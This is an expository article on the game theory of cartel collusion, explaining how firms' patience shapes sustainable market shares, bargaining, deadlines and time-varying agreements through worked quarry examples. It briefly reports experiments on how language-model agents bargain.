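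Product differences also protect a cartel from an outsider, because customers who prefer a member's product will pay somewhat more for it. In a version of the two-seller example with three similar products, each seller has a unit cost of €2 and sells 14 units, minus three for every euro of its own price, plus one for every euro of each rival's price. Under competition, each charges €5 and earns €27. If two of them collude and the third maximizes its own profit each month, the two charge €5.82 and earn about €29.20 each, while the outsider charges €5.27 and earns about €32.10. The two members need a discount factor of only about 0.36 to sustain this. However, their gain is small compared with what they would gain if all three colluded at €8 and earned €36 each, so a patient pair would have good reason to offer the third seller a concession before colluding without it.

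## Theory: how patience affects bargaining over shares

The minimum shares rule out some divisions of the market but usually leave a wide range. Two quarries with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 can sustain the monopoly price with any split that gives the patient one at least 10% of sales and the impatient one at least 40%. They still have to bargain over the other 50%, and the impatient quarry is in the weaker position because it will accept a smaller share rather than argue for another month while prices stay at cost. But the patient quarry cannot push the other's share below 40%, because the impatient quarry would then defect.

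Disagreements over shares do break up cartels. Andersson quotes a 2002 survey by Levenstein and Suslow, who found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes they studied and were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion.

### Bargaining by turns

The usual model of bargaining over shares comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players have to divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, a period passes and the player who refused makes the next proposal, and so on without limit. A player accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as refusing and proposing next period, so the proposer offers exactly that much.

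Let δ₁ be the discount factor of the patient player and δ₂ that of the impatient one. If the patient player gets x when it proposes, and the impatient player gets y when it proposes, then

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

which gives x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the more patient player gets about 69% of the total if it proposes first. Waiting one period reduces the value of its share by 5%, compared with 10% for the other player, so it ends up with about twice as much. Proposing first also helps. If both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 53%.

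Rubinstein also considers players who pay a fixed sum for each period of delay. If the first proposer pays less than the other, it gets the whole pie.

### When the floor limits the bargain

Andersson places this bargaining game before the repeated pricing game. Two firms take turns proposing a price and a division of the market. They may propose only agreements that would hold, so each firm must get at least its floor. They earn nothing until they agree, and cannot renegotiate afterwards. Both gain from a larger total profit, so they settle on the monopoly price and bargain only over shares. Each pair of discount factors that allows collusion leads to a single outcome, which the firms reach in the first round.

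When both firms are patient and not too different, the floors don't affect the split, which is Rubinstein's. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the floors are 5% and 10%, far below the 69% and 31% that the firms agree on.

When one firm is clearly less patient, the smallest share that keeps it from defecting determines the split. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, bargaining alone would give the impatient firm 13% if the patient firm proposes first. The impatient firm would defect at that share, so the patient firm has to offer it 40%. This can happen even when both discount factors are high. With 0.99 and 0.9, bargaining alone would give the impatient firm 8%, but it needs 10% to keep colluding.

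When both firms are impatient, whichever one proposes offers the other the smallest share at which it will collude and keeps the rest, because neither is willing to wait for its turn to propose. With discount factors of 0.6 and 0.58, the more patient firm gets 58% if it proposes first and 40% if it does not, so the order of proposing matters far more than the small difference in patience.

The table applies Andersson's formulas to a patient firm with a discount factor of 0.9 and a range of less patient partners.

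| Discount factor of impatient firm | Its floor | Its share from bargaining alone, patient firm first | Its agreed share, patient firm first | Its agreed share, impatient firm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 2% | 80% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 6% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.76 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 29% | 29% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 47% | 47% | 53% |

The impatient firm's share falls and then rises as it becomes more patient. Against a partner with a discount factor of 0.9 who proposes first, the turning point is about 0.76. Below that, extra patience makes the firm easier to keep from defecting, so the patient firm concedes less. Above it, extra patience only makes the firm a tougher negotiator. This reversal is the main result of *On the role of patience in collusive Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson 2008), the published version of the model. It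 makes patience hard to infer from market shares, since the firm gets 40% with a discount factor of either 0.6 or 0.87.

If the patient firm proposes first, the impatient firm gets more than half the market only when its discount factor is below 1/2. So when economists write that patient members must concede a larger share to an impatient one, they mean larger than it would get through bargaining strength alone, which may be less than half the market. With a discount factor of 0.6, the impatient firm gets three times the share it could have won by bargaining but still sells less than its partner.

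An impatient firm that proposes first gets somewhat more than its floor. If its discount factor is 0.6, the patient firm could refuse its offer and take 60% next period, which is worth 54% to it now. The impatient firm therefore offers 54% and keeps 46%. If the patient firm's discount factor were 0.8, the impatient firm would keep 52%.

In his doctoral thesis, *Bargaining and Communication in Games* (2008), Andersson notes that the most patient firm earns the highest profit even where the least patient one has the largest share of sales. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 and the patient firm proposing first, the patient firm's 40% share has a present value of four months of the cartel's joint profit, while the impatient firm's 60% is worth only one month. The exceptions are pairs of almost equally patient firms, in which the less patient firm can earn more than the other by proposing first.

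Differences in interest rates matter much more for bargaining over shares than for stability. Firms that discount at 8% and 27.5% a year could sustain almost any split if they noticed price cuts within a month. But if they took turns making monthly offers and the patient firm went first, Rubinstein's formula would give it 76%. Faster offers would barely change this, because the split depends on the ratio of the firms' losses from waiting, not the size of those losses.

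Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for real cartels. Andersson shows that the firms reach the same agreement if they keep competing while they negotiate, but this relies on competition earning them nothing, as it does for sellers of identical goods. Firms with distinct products would have less to lose from delay. The model also treats a deal as final, whereas real cartel members can reopen one. In *An agreeable collusive equilibrium in differential games with asymmetric players* (2020), players discount at different rates, can bargain again at every moment, and fall back on competition if they fail to agree. The paper's method finds a division that no player wants to reopen, if one exists.

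### Why Harrington's firms split equally

In Harrington's 1989 model, two firms with discount factors above 1/2 share the market equally however much their patience differs. Harrington does not model offers and refusals. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, a rule by the mathematician John Nash that selects the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains from agreeing. If price and shares stay constant, and the patient firm has a share s of a joint profit Π, that product is

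[sΠ / (1 − δ₁)] × [(1 − s)Π / (1 − δ₂)]

The discount factors multiply the product by the same amount for every s, so the product is always highest at s = 1/2. The firms can sustain an equal split if neither firm's floor exceeds 50%. If the impatient firm's floor is above 50%, the rule gives that firm exactly its floor, which is the sustainable split closest to equal.

Andersson thinks a difference between firms ought to affect the bargain, and finds it surprising that firms with different discount factors end up with equal shares. He attributes this to the restriction to constant shares. With constant shares, a discount factor only rescales a firm's profits, and Nash's rule gives the same shares when profits are rescaled. Other differences do affect the outcome under Harrington's method. In *The Determination of Price and Output Quotas in a Heterogeneous Cartel* (1991), Harrington applies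 it to firms with different costs and finds that they agree on a higher price than the low-cost firm would charge as a monopolist.

Which model fits better depends on why the members want to settle. If they want to avoid delay, the more patient member has more bargaining power, as Andersson says. They may instead fear that each refusal could end the talks for good, because someone walks out or an investigator turns up. If both see the same risk, it reduces the expected value of each member's share by the same fraction, and the split is close to equal whatever their discount factors. Either motive seems possible for a secret cartel that meets in a hotel a few times a year.

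The two models' predictions differ most when both members are fairly patient. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, one model gives each firm 50%, while the other gives the more patient firm 69% and the less patient firm 31%. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 and the patient firm proposing first, both models give the impatient firm 60%.

### Bargaining against a deadline

Talks may also have to end by a fixed date, for instance because customers are about to sign yearly contracts. Such a deadline can matter more than discounting.

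Suppose first that both sides know the deadline. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, take Rubinstein's game and stop it after n rounds. In the last round the proposer can demand everything, since a refusal leaves both with nothing. With two rounds, the first proposer knows that the other will take everything in round two, which is worth δ now, so it offers δ and keeps 1 − δ. Reasoning back from n rounds, it keeps

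1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … up to the power n − 1

and the other accepts at once. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both, the first proposer gets 100% if there is one round, 10% if there are two, 91% if there are three and 18% if there are four. The swings die down towards the 53% of the game without a deadline. When time is short, power belongs to whoever makes the last offer, and patience hardly matters. In a two-round negotiation between members with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, where the patient one starts, the impatient one gets 60%, compared with 13% if they could go on forever.

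Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analyse two automated agents that can make offers at any time, each with a firm deadline the other does not know. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline arrives, and the agent facing it then concedes everything. An agent that offers a compromise reveals that its deadline is probably early, so the other should refuse and wait. An agent whose offer is accepted learns that it offered too much. In most cases, an agent's discount factor does not affect its payoff.

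The result depends on its assumptions. Agents in Sandholm and Vulkan's model know the size of the surplus and the odds of each possible deadline, as Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings explain in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*. Fatima and colleagues make both uncertain and have agents concede over time, some early and others only near the end. The agent with the longer deadline still gets a price that gives it the whole surplus. But discounting still affects payoffs, because the agents also care when they agree.

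None of this work is about cartels, and a cartel could not sustain the extreme outcome, because a member that conceded everything would defect. If the logic carried over, the member whose deadline came first would be pushed down to its floor. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the floors are 10% and 40%, so the impatient member would get 40% if its own deadline came first and 90% if the patient member's did. These are deadlines for reaching a deal. A known date for leaving the market would also affect a member's incentive to defect.

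Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, studies threats to walk away that are credible because some negotiators really are stubborn and others can pass as stubborn. If one side can set a deadline, that side gains bargaining power, and the outcome becomes unique and efficient.

### How negotiators behave

People respond to patience less mechanically than the players in Rubinstein's model. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness shaped the outcome along with rational calculation. Players adjusted their opening proposals based on the previous agreement and tended to refuse offers they found unfair.

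Language models also split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts as buyer and seller, and told each side the other's discount factor. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 got 40% of the surplus, where theory predicts 13%. With the discount factors swapped, the buyer got 71%, where theory predicts 91%. The swap therefore moved the buyer's share in the predicted direction, but by about 31 percentage points instead of 78. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the variation their design explains, but the design explains only 15% of all the variation, and that calculation leaves out which company made the model. Buyers averaged 40% when OpenAI's models played both sides and 70% when Alibaba's did, a gap about as large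 as the one from swapping the discount factors.

A principal can also set such an agent's bargaining patience separately from the principal's own cost of delay. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt gave them a factor of 0.9.

Language models handle deadlines measured in minutes worse than deadlines measured in turns, or at least did in late 2025. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated a job offer with a limit of four to six minutes. Only 4% of pairs reached a deal when they were told the time limit just at the start, compared with 32% when they also saw the remaining time at every turn. With a limit on turns instead of minutes, about 99% reached a deal. The offers were equally good with and without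 the countdown, but an agent that could see it was six times as likely to accept one. The theory of deadlines assumes that an agent knows when its time is up, but without a clock these agents mostly let the deadline pass.

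## Theory: how shares change over time

Most of the agreements described so far keep each member's share constant from month to month. Members with different discount factors can usually do better. An impatient member values this month's sales far more than next year's, while a patient one values them almost equally, so both gain if the impatient member sells more at first and less later.

### Trading early profit for late profit

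Suppose two quarries with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 split the monopoly profit of €100,000 a month equally. The patient quarry gives up €10,000 of this month's profit in return for €13,000 next month. That repayment is worth €11,700 to it today, so it gains €1,700. The impatient quarry values the repayment at €7,800 today, so it gains €2,200. In effect, the patient quarry has made a loan at 30% a month. It would break even at 11%, and the impatient quarry would pay up to 67%. They can arrange this by moving customers from one to the other, and their joint profit stays the same in both months.

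The quarries can push the trade much further, up to a point where it breaks down:

| Plan | Present value to patient quarry | Present value to impatient quarry | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares throughout | €500,000 | €125,000 | Yes |
| Impatient quarry sells everything for two months, then nothing | €810,000 | €160,000 | No |
| Impatient quarry sells everything for one month, then 40% | €540,000 | €160,000 | Yes |

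The patient quarry values €810,000 today as highly as €81,000 every month, and the impatient quarry values €160,000 today as highly as €64,000 every month. These monthly amounts total €145,000, although the market never yields more than €100,000 a month. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed more generally that players who discount differently can typically get more by spreading payoffs over time than any average of what they could get in single periods, which is impossible if they discount equally.

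Agranov, Kim and Yariv tested such trades in the laboratory, and their *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (2023) gives a rule for the best time to switch. A euro received in month t adds (1 − δ)δ^(t − 1) to a player's monthly equivalent. The sum of the two players' equivalents is largest when each month's profit goes to the player for whom this amount is larger. For the two quarries, the impatient one receives the profit for the first four months and the patient one receives it from then on, which brings the sum to about €153,000.

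Ordinary interest rates make the trade much slower. When firms discount at 8% and 27.5% a year, the impatient firm makes all the sales for 83 months under the same rule, almost seven years. The monthly equivalents would then add up to about €140,000, but the patient firm would have sold nothing until then, relying on a promise that no court would enforce. The gains also depend on a long horizon. Fujishige and Chen (2013) show that two players with unequal discount factors can generally reach more combinations of payoffs as their horizon lengthens, because they can trade more flexibly.

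The gain from lending also depends on why a firm is impatient. Suppose both quarries discount at 0.9 a month for interest, but one has only a two-thirds chance of surviving each month, so its discount factor is 0.6. The other quarry is repaid only if the borrower survives, so it also values a promised euro at 0.9 × 2/3, or €0.60. Because both value the repayment equally, there is no gain from lending. A firm that pays a lot to borrow is a good partner for this kind of trade, but a firm close to bankruptcy may not be.

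### Why many trades cannot hold

The most profitable plan in the table breaks down in the third month. By then the impatient quarry has collected everything due to it, so a price war can't hurt it. It undercuts and takes another €100,000. The patient quarry foresees this, so it will not agree to the plan. To keep the impatient quarry in the cartel, the patient quarry has to leave it the 40% floor permanently. In the last plan in the table, the impatient quarry does just as well as in the plan that fails. The patient quarry gets €270,000 less, but still does better than with equal shares.

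Lehrer and Pauzner warn that players cannot sustain many of these trades, however patient they are, even when each player would get more in total than it could secure alone. In the gravel market, the floor of 1 − δ shrinks towards zero as the impatient quarry becomes more patient, but only because a quarry there earns nothing once collusion ends. Suppose instead that each quarry could always earn €20,000 a month by itself, perhaps by selling to nearby builders. A plan might give the impatient quarry the whole market for a year and €10,000 a month after that. The whole plan could be worth far more to it than €20,000 a month. But once the year was over, the quarry would earn twice as much by leaving, so it would leave however patient it was.

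Unequal discount factors change the folk theorem, the standard result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure alone. Each player's expected future payoff must now be at least that much at every date, not just at the start. *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs with unequal discounting* (Sugaya 2015) shows that, under certain conditions, this is the only restriction left as all players become very patient, even if they observe only a public signal and not one another's actions. One condition is that the signal must help to show which of any two players is more likely to have cheated. The group can then punish the likely cheater by moving some of its future profit to the other player, which wastes nothing. A market price alone may fail this test because it falls whoever cheats, so figures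 for each member's sales would be more useful.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, drop another common assumption, that players can coordinate on a random event they all observe, such as a coin toss. They point out that antitrust law can forbid the talks rival firms might use to arrange this. They find that when discount factors can be arbitrarily far apart, players can together reach nearly any combination of payoffs that each could reach separately in one period. For example, suppose two quarries have discount factors of 0.999 and 0.5, and the impatient one sells everything for five months and the patient one sells everything afterwards. The monthly equivalent is €99,500 for the patient quarry and €96,900 for the impatient one, so each gets almost the whole monopoly profit.

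The quarries could not sustain that plan either. Dasgupta and Ghosh also work out which payoffs players can sustain. To reach the more generous ones, their strategies start with a temporary phase, which they call a turnpike, before a permanent one. If a player cheats on the turnpike, the others punish it and then resume the plan where it broke off. Their reward for punishing comes only in the permanent phase.

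Most of these theorems describe what happens as discount factors approach 1, so they reveal little about a particular cartel. Dasgupta and Ghosh themselves note that repeated dealings are a far better explanation for cooperation when the required discount factor is 0.7 than when it is 0.9999.

### Impatient firms sell first

Obara and Zincenko assume fixed discount factors and sellers of identical goods who can divide sales as they like. They study efficient agreements, in which no member can gain without another losing. In most of these, the price is at the monopoly level from the start and only the shares change. The less patient firms begin selling no later than the more patient ones, and shares eventually become constant. As in the loan between the two quarries, a patient firm with early sales and an impatient firm with later sales both gain by swapping.

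Take three quarries with discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A schedule of this kind could run as follows:

| Months | Patient quarry (0.9) | Middle quarry (0.8) | Impatient quarry (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 and 4 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 onwards | 40% | 20% | 40% |

At every date, each quarry expects future profits worth at least the €100,000 it could take by undercutting, so no quarry gains by breaking the schedule. The middle quarry waits two months for its first sale, but at the start its future profits are still worth €110,000. Constant shares worth as much to each quarry would have to be 26%, 22% and 78%, which add up to 126% of the market.

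Obara and Zincenko find that the most patient and the most impatient firm tend to dominate the market in the long run. If a firm has more than its floor late in the agreement, it can trade the excess to the most patient firm for earlier profit, and both gain. So every firm except the most patient ends up at its floor, and the most patient firm gets whatever remains. With discount factors of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6, the long-run shares are 35%, 10%, 15% and 40%. The most impatient firm needs its large share to stay in the agreement, while the most patient firm is willing to wait for its own. This is only a tendency, because if the last firm's discount factor were 0.3, its floor would be 70% and the most patient firm would be left with 5%.

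The long-run shares look less plausible at ordinary interest rates. If members notice price cuts within a month, the floors at those rates are only about 2% or less, so every firm but the most patient would eventually sell almost nothing. Reaching those shares could take years, and many cartels may break up or be caught first.

### A patient leader and its rivals

In some of Obara and Zincenko's efficient agreements, the price starts below the monopoly level and rises quickly towards it. This can happen when the agreement strongly favours one side. Ortner works out these cases for a cartel whose leader is at least as patient as its rivals, which all have the same discount factor.

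Suppose the agreement is designed only to benefit the leader. With seven firms, a discount factor of 0.92 for the leader and 0.9 for the rest, the best constant agreement gives each rival its floor of 10% and the leader 40%. The leader can do better by making all the sales this month and giving the rivals their 10% shares from next month. The agreement is then worth only €90,000 to each rival today instead of €100,000, so the price must fall until a rival could earn no more than €90,000 by undercutting. The leader earns €90,000 this month instead of €40,000, because it accepts one price cut of 10% instead of giving 10% to each of six rivals. With only one rival, the leader would gain nothing, because the 10% price cut would replace a single 10% share. Consistent with this, Ortner finds that an agreement between two equally efficient firms has no opening phase.

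The leader can put off paying the rivals for longer, but each month of delay lowers the price in all the months before it. Ortner's formula shows when the delay stops paying. Write r for the rivals' discount factor divided by the leader's. Counting the first month as month 0, the opening phase ends at the first month t for which

1 + r + r² + … + r to the power t ≥ number of rivals

The right side reflects the payments the leader avoids by waiting another month, and the left side reflects what it loses through lower prices. Here r is 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978, and there are six rivals. The sum is 5.68 for t = 5 and 6.56 for t = 6, so the opening phase lasts six months. The first price is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, of the monopoly price.

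Ortner sets production cost to zero, so his prices correspond to the gap between price and cost. If the quarries' cost is €10, and builders buy 10,000 tonnes a month at any price up to €20, the agreement looks like this:

| Month | Price per tonne | Joint profit, equal to what each rival's future is worth | Leader's share | Each rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €15.31 | €53,100 | 100% | 0% |
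| 2 | €15.90 | €59,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | €16.56 | €65,600 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | €17.29 | €72,900 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | €18.10 | €81,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | €19.00 | €90,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 7 onwards | €20.00 | €100,000 | 40% | 10% |

In every month, each rival's future profit is just enough to keep it from undercutting. The present value of the leader's profit rises from €500,000 under constant shares to about €640,000, while each rival's falls from €100,000 to about €53,000. The six rivals together lose about twice as much as the leader gains. The leader is therefore keeping more of the profit for itself, whereas the loan between the two quarries benefits both sides. It postpones the rivals' reward for as long as doing so raises its own profit, which Ortner likens to the delayed rewards in economic models of employment and other long contracts.

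Differences in patience have little to do with the rising price. If the rivals were as patient as the leader, the opening phase would still last five months. Less patient rivals make the phase longer and the first price lower. With a discount factor of 0.86 for the rivals, the phase lasts seven months, the price starts at 35% of the monopoly price, and the leader ends up with only 16% of the market.

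If the agreement favours the rivals, the order reverses. The six rivals first split the whole market equally at the monopoly price, while the leader sells nothing. Then all the firms move to the same constant shares, 40% for the leader and 10% for each rival. The more weight the agreement gives to the rivals' profits, the longer the leader waits, up to the point where its future profits are worth only the €100,000 it could take by undercutting. In the example, the longest wait is 19 months, which makes the agreement worth about €158,000 to each rival and €100,000 to the leader. If the agreement gives equal weight to both sides, it starts with the constant shares.

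Ortner also lets buyers' maximum price vary at random. In a boom, the profit at stake today rises while expected future profit stays the same, so undercutting is more tempting and the rivals need larger shares. Even small changes in demand can move shares a lot. With the same seven firms, suppose buyers will pay 2% more than average in good months and 2% less in bad ones. Each rival then needs 11.8% of sales in a good month and 8.2% in a bad one, which leaves the leader with 29% in good months and 51% in bad ones.

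The opening phase looks less extreme when capacity is limited, because the leader sells all it can produce and the rivals serve the remaining buyers. The market could have been divided the same way before the cartel formed, in which case the cartel begins by freezing shares and raising the price, and the rivals gain share later.

Ortner suggests that a slowly rising price combined with a falling share for the largest firm may be a sign of collusion. Several detected cartels, including those in lysine and vitamins, raised prices gradually. But Harrington has shown that a cartel may also do this to avoid attracting antitrust authorities' attention, so the pattern is weak evidence about either leadership or patience. A falling share for the largest firm is also easy to mistake for competition, as American courts may have done with US Steel in 1920.

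### Publishing prices in turn

All these agreements guarantee the impatient members a minimum share forever, which limits how much early profit members can trade for later profit. Price leadership can remove that limit. In Liu's model, a firm that publishes its price first gains nothing by cutting it, since later firms can immediately undercut the new price. An impatient firm that always publishes first therefore needs no future profit to stick to the agreement, and its share can fall to zero.

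Liu divides the profit by Nash's bargaining rule. With constant shares, the same rule led Harrington's two firms to split the market equally. Liu lets the shares change over time and finds that the least patient firms have the largest shares at first. Firms then drop out of the market, the least patient first, until the most patient firm has all of it. The price stays at the monopoly level throughout.

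For the quarries with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the impatient one would make all the sales for three months, 46% of them in the fourth, and none after that. Its profit would be worth €206,000 today, and the patient quarry's about €695,000. Both do much better than with equal shares, which would give them €125,000 and €500,000. If the quarries set prices at the same time, the same bargaining rule would still give the impatient quarry €206,000, but the patient one would get only about €464,000. So the patient quarry gets the whole benefit of pricing in turn, as it no longer has to leave 40% of the market to the other.

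The impatient quarry ends up with no sales, although it can still produce. It stays out only because the patient quarry can always undercut it before any builder buys. If the impatient quarry could offer builders a secret discount after the last price was published, it would do so in the fourth month, when its share is due to be only 46% and it has no later sales to lose.

### What members must see and agree on

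Ortner's results, like Obara and Zincenko's, depend on firms being able to divide the market precisely. In both models, firms that tie for the lowest price can choose how to split the buyers. In Obara and Zincenko's model, they do this by communicating. In Ortner's, each firm names a number along with its price, and firms that tie for the lowest price share sales in proportion to their numbers. Every firm also sees all past prices. Liu's firms name shares too, but they need faster information, because a firm that publishes late must see the earlier prices before buyers act on them.

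Shares that change over time are harder for a cartel to coordinate than constant shares. Members must agree on when each share will change, and the patient members must trust the others to accept smaller shares later. Sellers who never talk could hardly agree on such a schedule, and one that lost customers could not tell whether a rival was taking its turn or cheating.

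## Theory: deadlines and hidden impatience

The agreements described so far assume that every member always has another month ahead of it, and that the others know how much it values that month. In practice, members retire, sell up or close, often without telling the others.

A known end date affects the incentive to cooperate differently from a low discount factor. A quarry with a discount factor of 0.6 has the same incentive every month, so a constant 40% of sales is enough to keep it from cheating. A quarry that is due to close in December has a lot to lose by cheating in January but nothing to lose by cheating in December, however patient it is.

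### When everyone knows the last month

Suppose the two quarries know that the gravel market will close after month 12. The agreement fails in month 12, then in month 11, and so on back to the first month, because a quarry that expects no cooperation next month has nothing to lose by undercutting now. This argument, called backward induction, holds even if both quarries have a discount factor of 1.

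The argument requires that all members stop on the same date and that this date be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The last month must have only one possible competitive outcome. Each member must also follow this reasoning and expect the others to. If one player might instead be the sort who copies the other's last move, cooperation can survive for a time in a game of fixed length, as Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982.

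The gravel market narrowly fails that last condition. If the quarries quote prices in whole cents, both can charge €10.01 in month 12 and earn about €100 each. Neither gains by cutting to €10, because it would then earn nothing. They can therefore agree to charge €10.01 in the last month if nobody has cheated and €10 if somebody has. The threat of losing that €100 supports a slightly higher price in month 11, the profits of both months support a higher one in month 10, and the amount at stake roughly doubles with each earlier month. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long enough horizon, the quarries could charge €20 until the last eleven months. They would have to agree on a different price for each of those eleven months, which would be difficult for a cartel.

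Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, drops the assumption that the end date is common knowledge. Two partners choose every period whether to work or shirk. Suppose working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Each partner knows its own exit date but not the other's, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves. If the dates are independent, the partners can cooperate until the last period. A partner with two periods left still works, because the other probably expects to stay longer and will work next period only if its partner works now. With these payoffs, cooperation requires each partner to have at least a 58% chance of staying from one period to the next. The requirement would be the same if neither knew its own date.

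Exit dates may also coincide, for instance because both partners depend on one big client. In the example, the simple trigger strategy fails once the chance of a shared date reaches 50%, because a partner near its own exit then expects the other to shirk next period anyway. Salmi shows that the partners can still cooperate as long as a shared date is not certain. They cooperate for a long time and begin to shirk at random as their own exits approach. Each period in which a partner works is then evidence that its exit is still some way off.

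### One member leaves and the others stay

In this example, three quarries all have a discount factor of 0.9, and one will close on a date they all know. The figures below are an original calculation using the incentive constraint, not a published result. The closing quarry gets its usual minimum of 10% of sales each month until its last, when it gets the whole market.

| Month | Leaver's share | Each other quarry's share | Value of staying to leaver | Value of staying to each other quarry |
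|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any month before the leaver's last | 10% | 45% | €100,000 | €450,000 |
| The leaver's last month | 100% | 0% | €100,000 | €450,000 |
| Afterwards | none | 50% | none | €500,000 |

Undercutting is worth just under €100,000 at every date, so nobody gains by it. In the month before its last, the leaver earns €10,000 and expects €100,000 the next month, which is worth €90,000 to it now, for a total of €100,000. The final month's payment replaces the endless stream of 10% shares that a permanent member would receive.

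The other two quarries give up very little by letting the leaver have that last month. If they refused, it would undercut them, the price would fall to cost, and they would make no profit that month anyway. The leaver would then have no reason to cooperate in the month before, nor, by the same reasoning, in any earlier month.

The remaining members must be willing to go a month without sales. Each needs a share of at least (1 − δ)/δ from the following month on, where δ is its own discount factor. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 11%, while one with 0.6 needs 67% instead of the usual minimum of 40%. If there were n members before the departure and the remaining ones split the market equally, the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/n. This is the same threshold as for n permanent members, so a single announced departure does not make collusion harder to sustain.

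Future profit also deters cheating only if a member would lose it by cheating. In a cartel of two, the quarry that stays inherits a monopoly when the other closes, whether or not it has cheated. It therefore has no future profit to lose and will undercut in the leaver's last month, so the agreement unravels just as if both were closing. To prevent this, at least two members must remain after the leaver closes, or a successor must take its place.

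A quarry could also abuse the arrangement by announcing its closure, collecting the month of monopoly profit, and then staying open. The others would have to treat that as cheating and start a price war.

### Staggered departures

Many organisations replace their members one at a time. Game theorists model this with overlapping generations, in which each player knows when it will leave and a new player then takes its place, so the group has no last period. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, shows that such a group can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if its members live long enough and overlap for long enough.

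Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, builds the strategies explicitly. The oldest player receives a bonus in its final periods, as the closing quarry does. A younger player might be tempted to cheat just before the oldest retires, when too little time is left to punish it before the retirement. If it does, the others compete until the retirement and then join the newcomer in punishing the cheater. Newcomers must therefore know what happened before they arrived.

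The managers of the two quarries could use such a scheme. Suppose each cares only about the profit earned during a term of 40 months and discounts it at 0.9 a month. The terms are staggered, so one manager retires every 20 months. The older manager gets 20% of sales, and the whole market in the last month before retirement. The younger one gets the rest. In the older manager's last month, the younger one sells nothing but expects future profits worth about €168,000, more than the €100,000 available from undercutting. If the managers retired on the same day, the price would fall to cost from the start.

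Both managers also do better than if they always split the market equally. At its start, a term is worth about €715,000 to each, instead of €493,000. The gain comes from the same trade as the loan between a patient and an impatient quarry, although these managers have identical discount factors. Because they are at different stages of their terms, each can have most of the sales early in their own term, when sales add most to the term's starting value.

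Kim and Morooka's *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2024) finds that the scope for this trade shrinks as players become more patient. If the younger manager could have the whole market throughout, each would receive the equivalent of 89% of the monopoly profit every month with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 55% with 0.99. These are upper limits, since the older manager would not accept having no sales.

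### Patience that others cannot see

Cartel members can observe one another's prices but not their discount factors. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study two players who each know only their own discount factor. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. If the players know each other's discount factors, grim trigger sustains cooperation as long as both are at least 1/3.

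When discount factors are hidden, patience alone is no longer enough. A player must also think the other is likely enough to cooperate, which depends on what the other believes about the player, and so on. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile if the player puts the chance that the other will cooperate at (1 − δ)/(2δ) or more, where δ is the player's own discount factor. This threshold falls with patience, from 75% at a discount factor of 0.4 to 50% at 0.5 and only 6% at 0.9. A very patient player can therefore risk one bad round, while a moderately patient one may refuse to cooperate with a partner who would have cooperated.

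Firms that never talk can learn about each other only from their prices, and the first to raise its price risks losing sales. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, describe two petrol stations on the same street, each deciding whether to raise its price or wait for the other to do so. They cite evidence from Quebec that a station charging two cents a litre more for a few hours can lose 35% to 50% of its sales that day.

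In their model, a firm is either patient or myopic, and only it knows which. Once a patient firm raises its price, another patient firm will follow, so each would rather let the other go first. They look at equilibria in which a patient firm raises its price with some probability each period. Every period without a price rise makes both firms more pessimistic about each other, so collusion becomes less likely to start over time. The chance never reaches zero, but two patient firms may wait forever. The table applies their formulas to Maor and Solan's payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.9 for patient players.

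| Initial belief that the other is patient | Chance that at least one of two patient players tries in the first period | Chance that two patient players never cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 1% |
| 20% | 39% | 20% |
| 10% or less | 0% | 100% |

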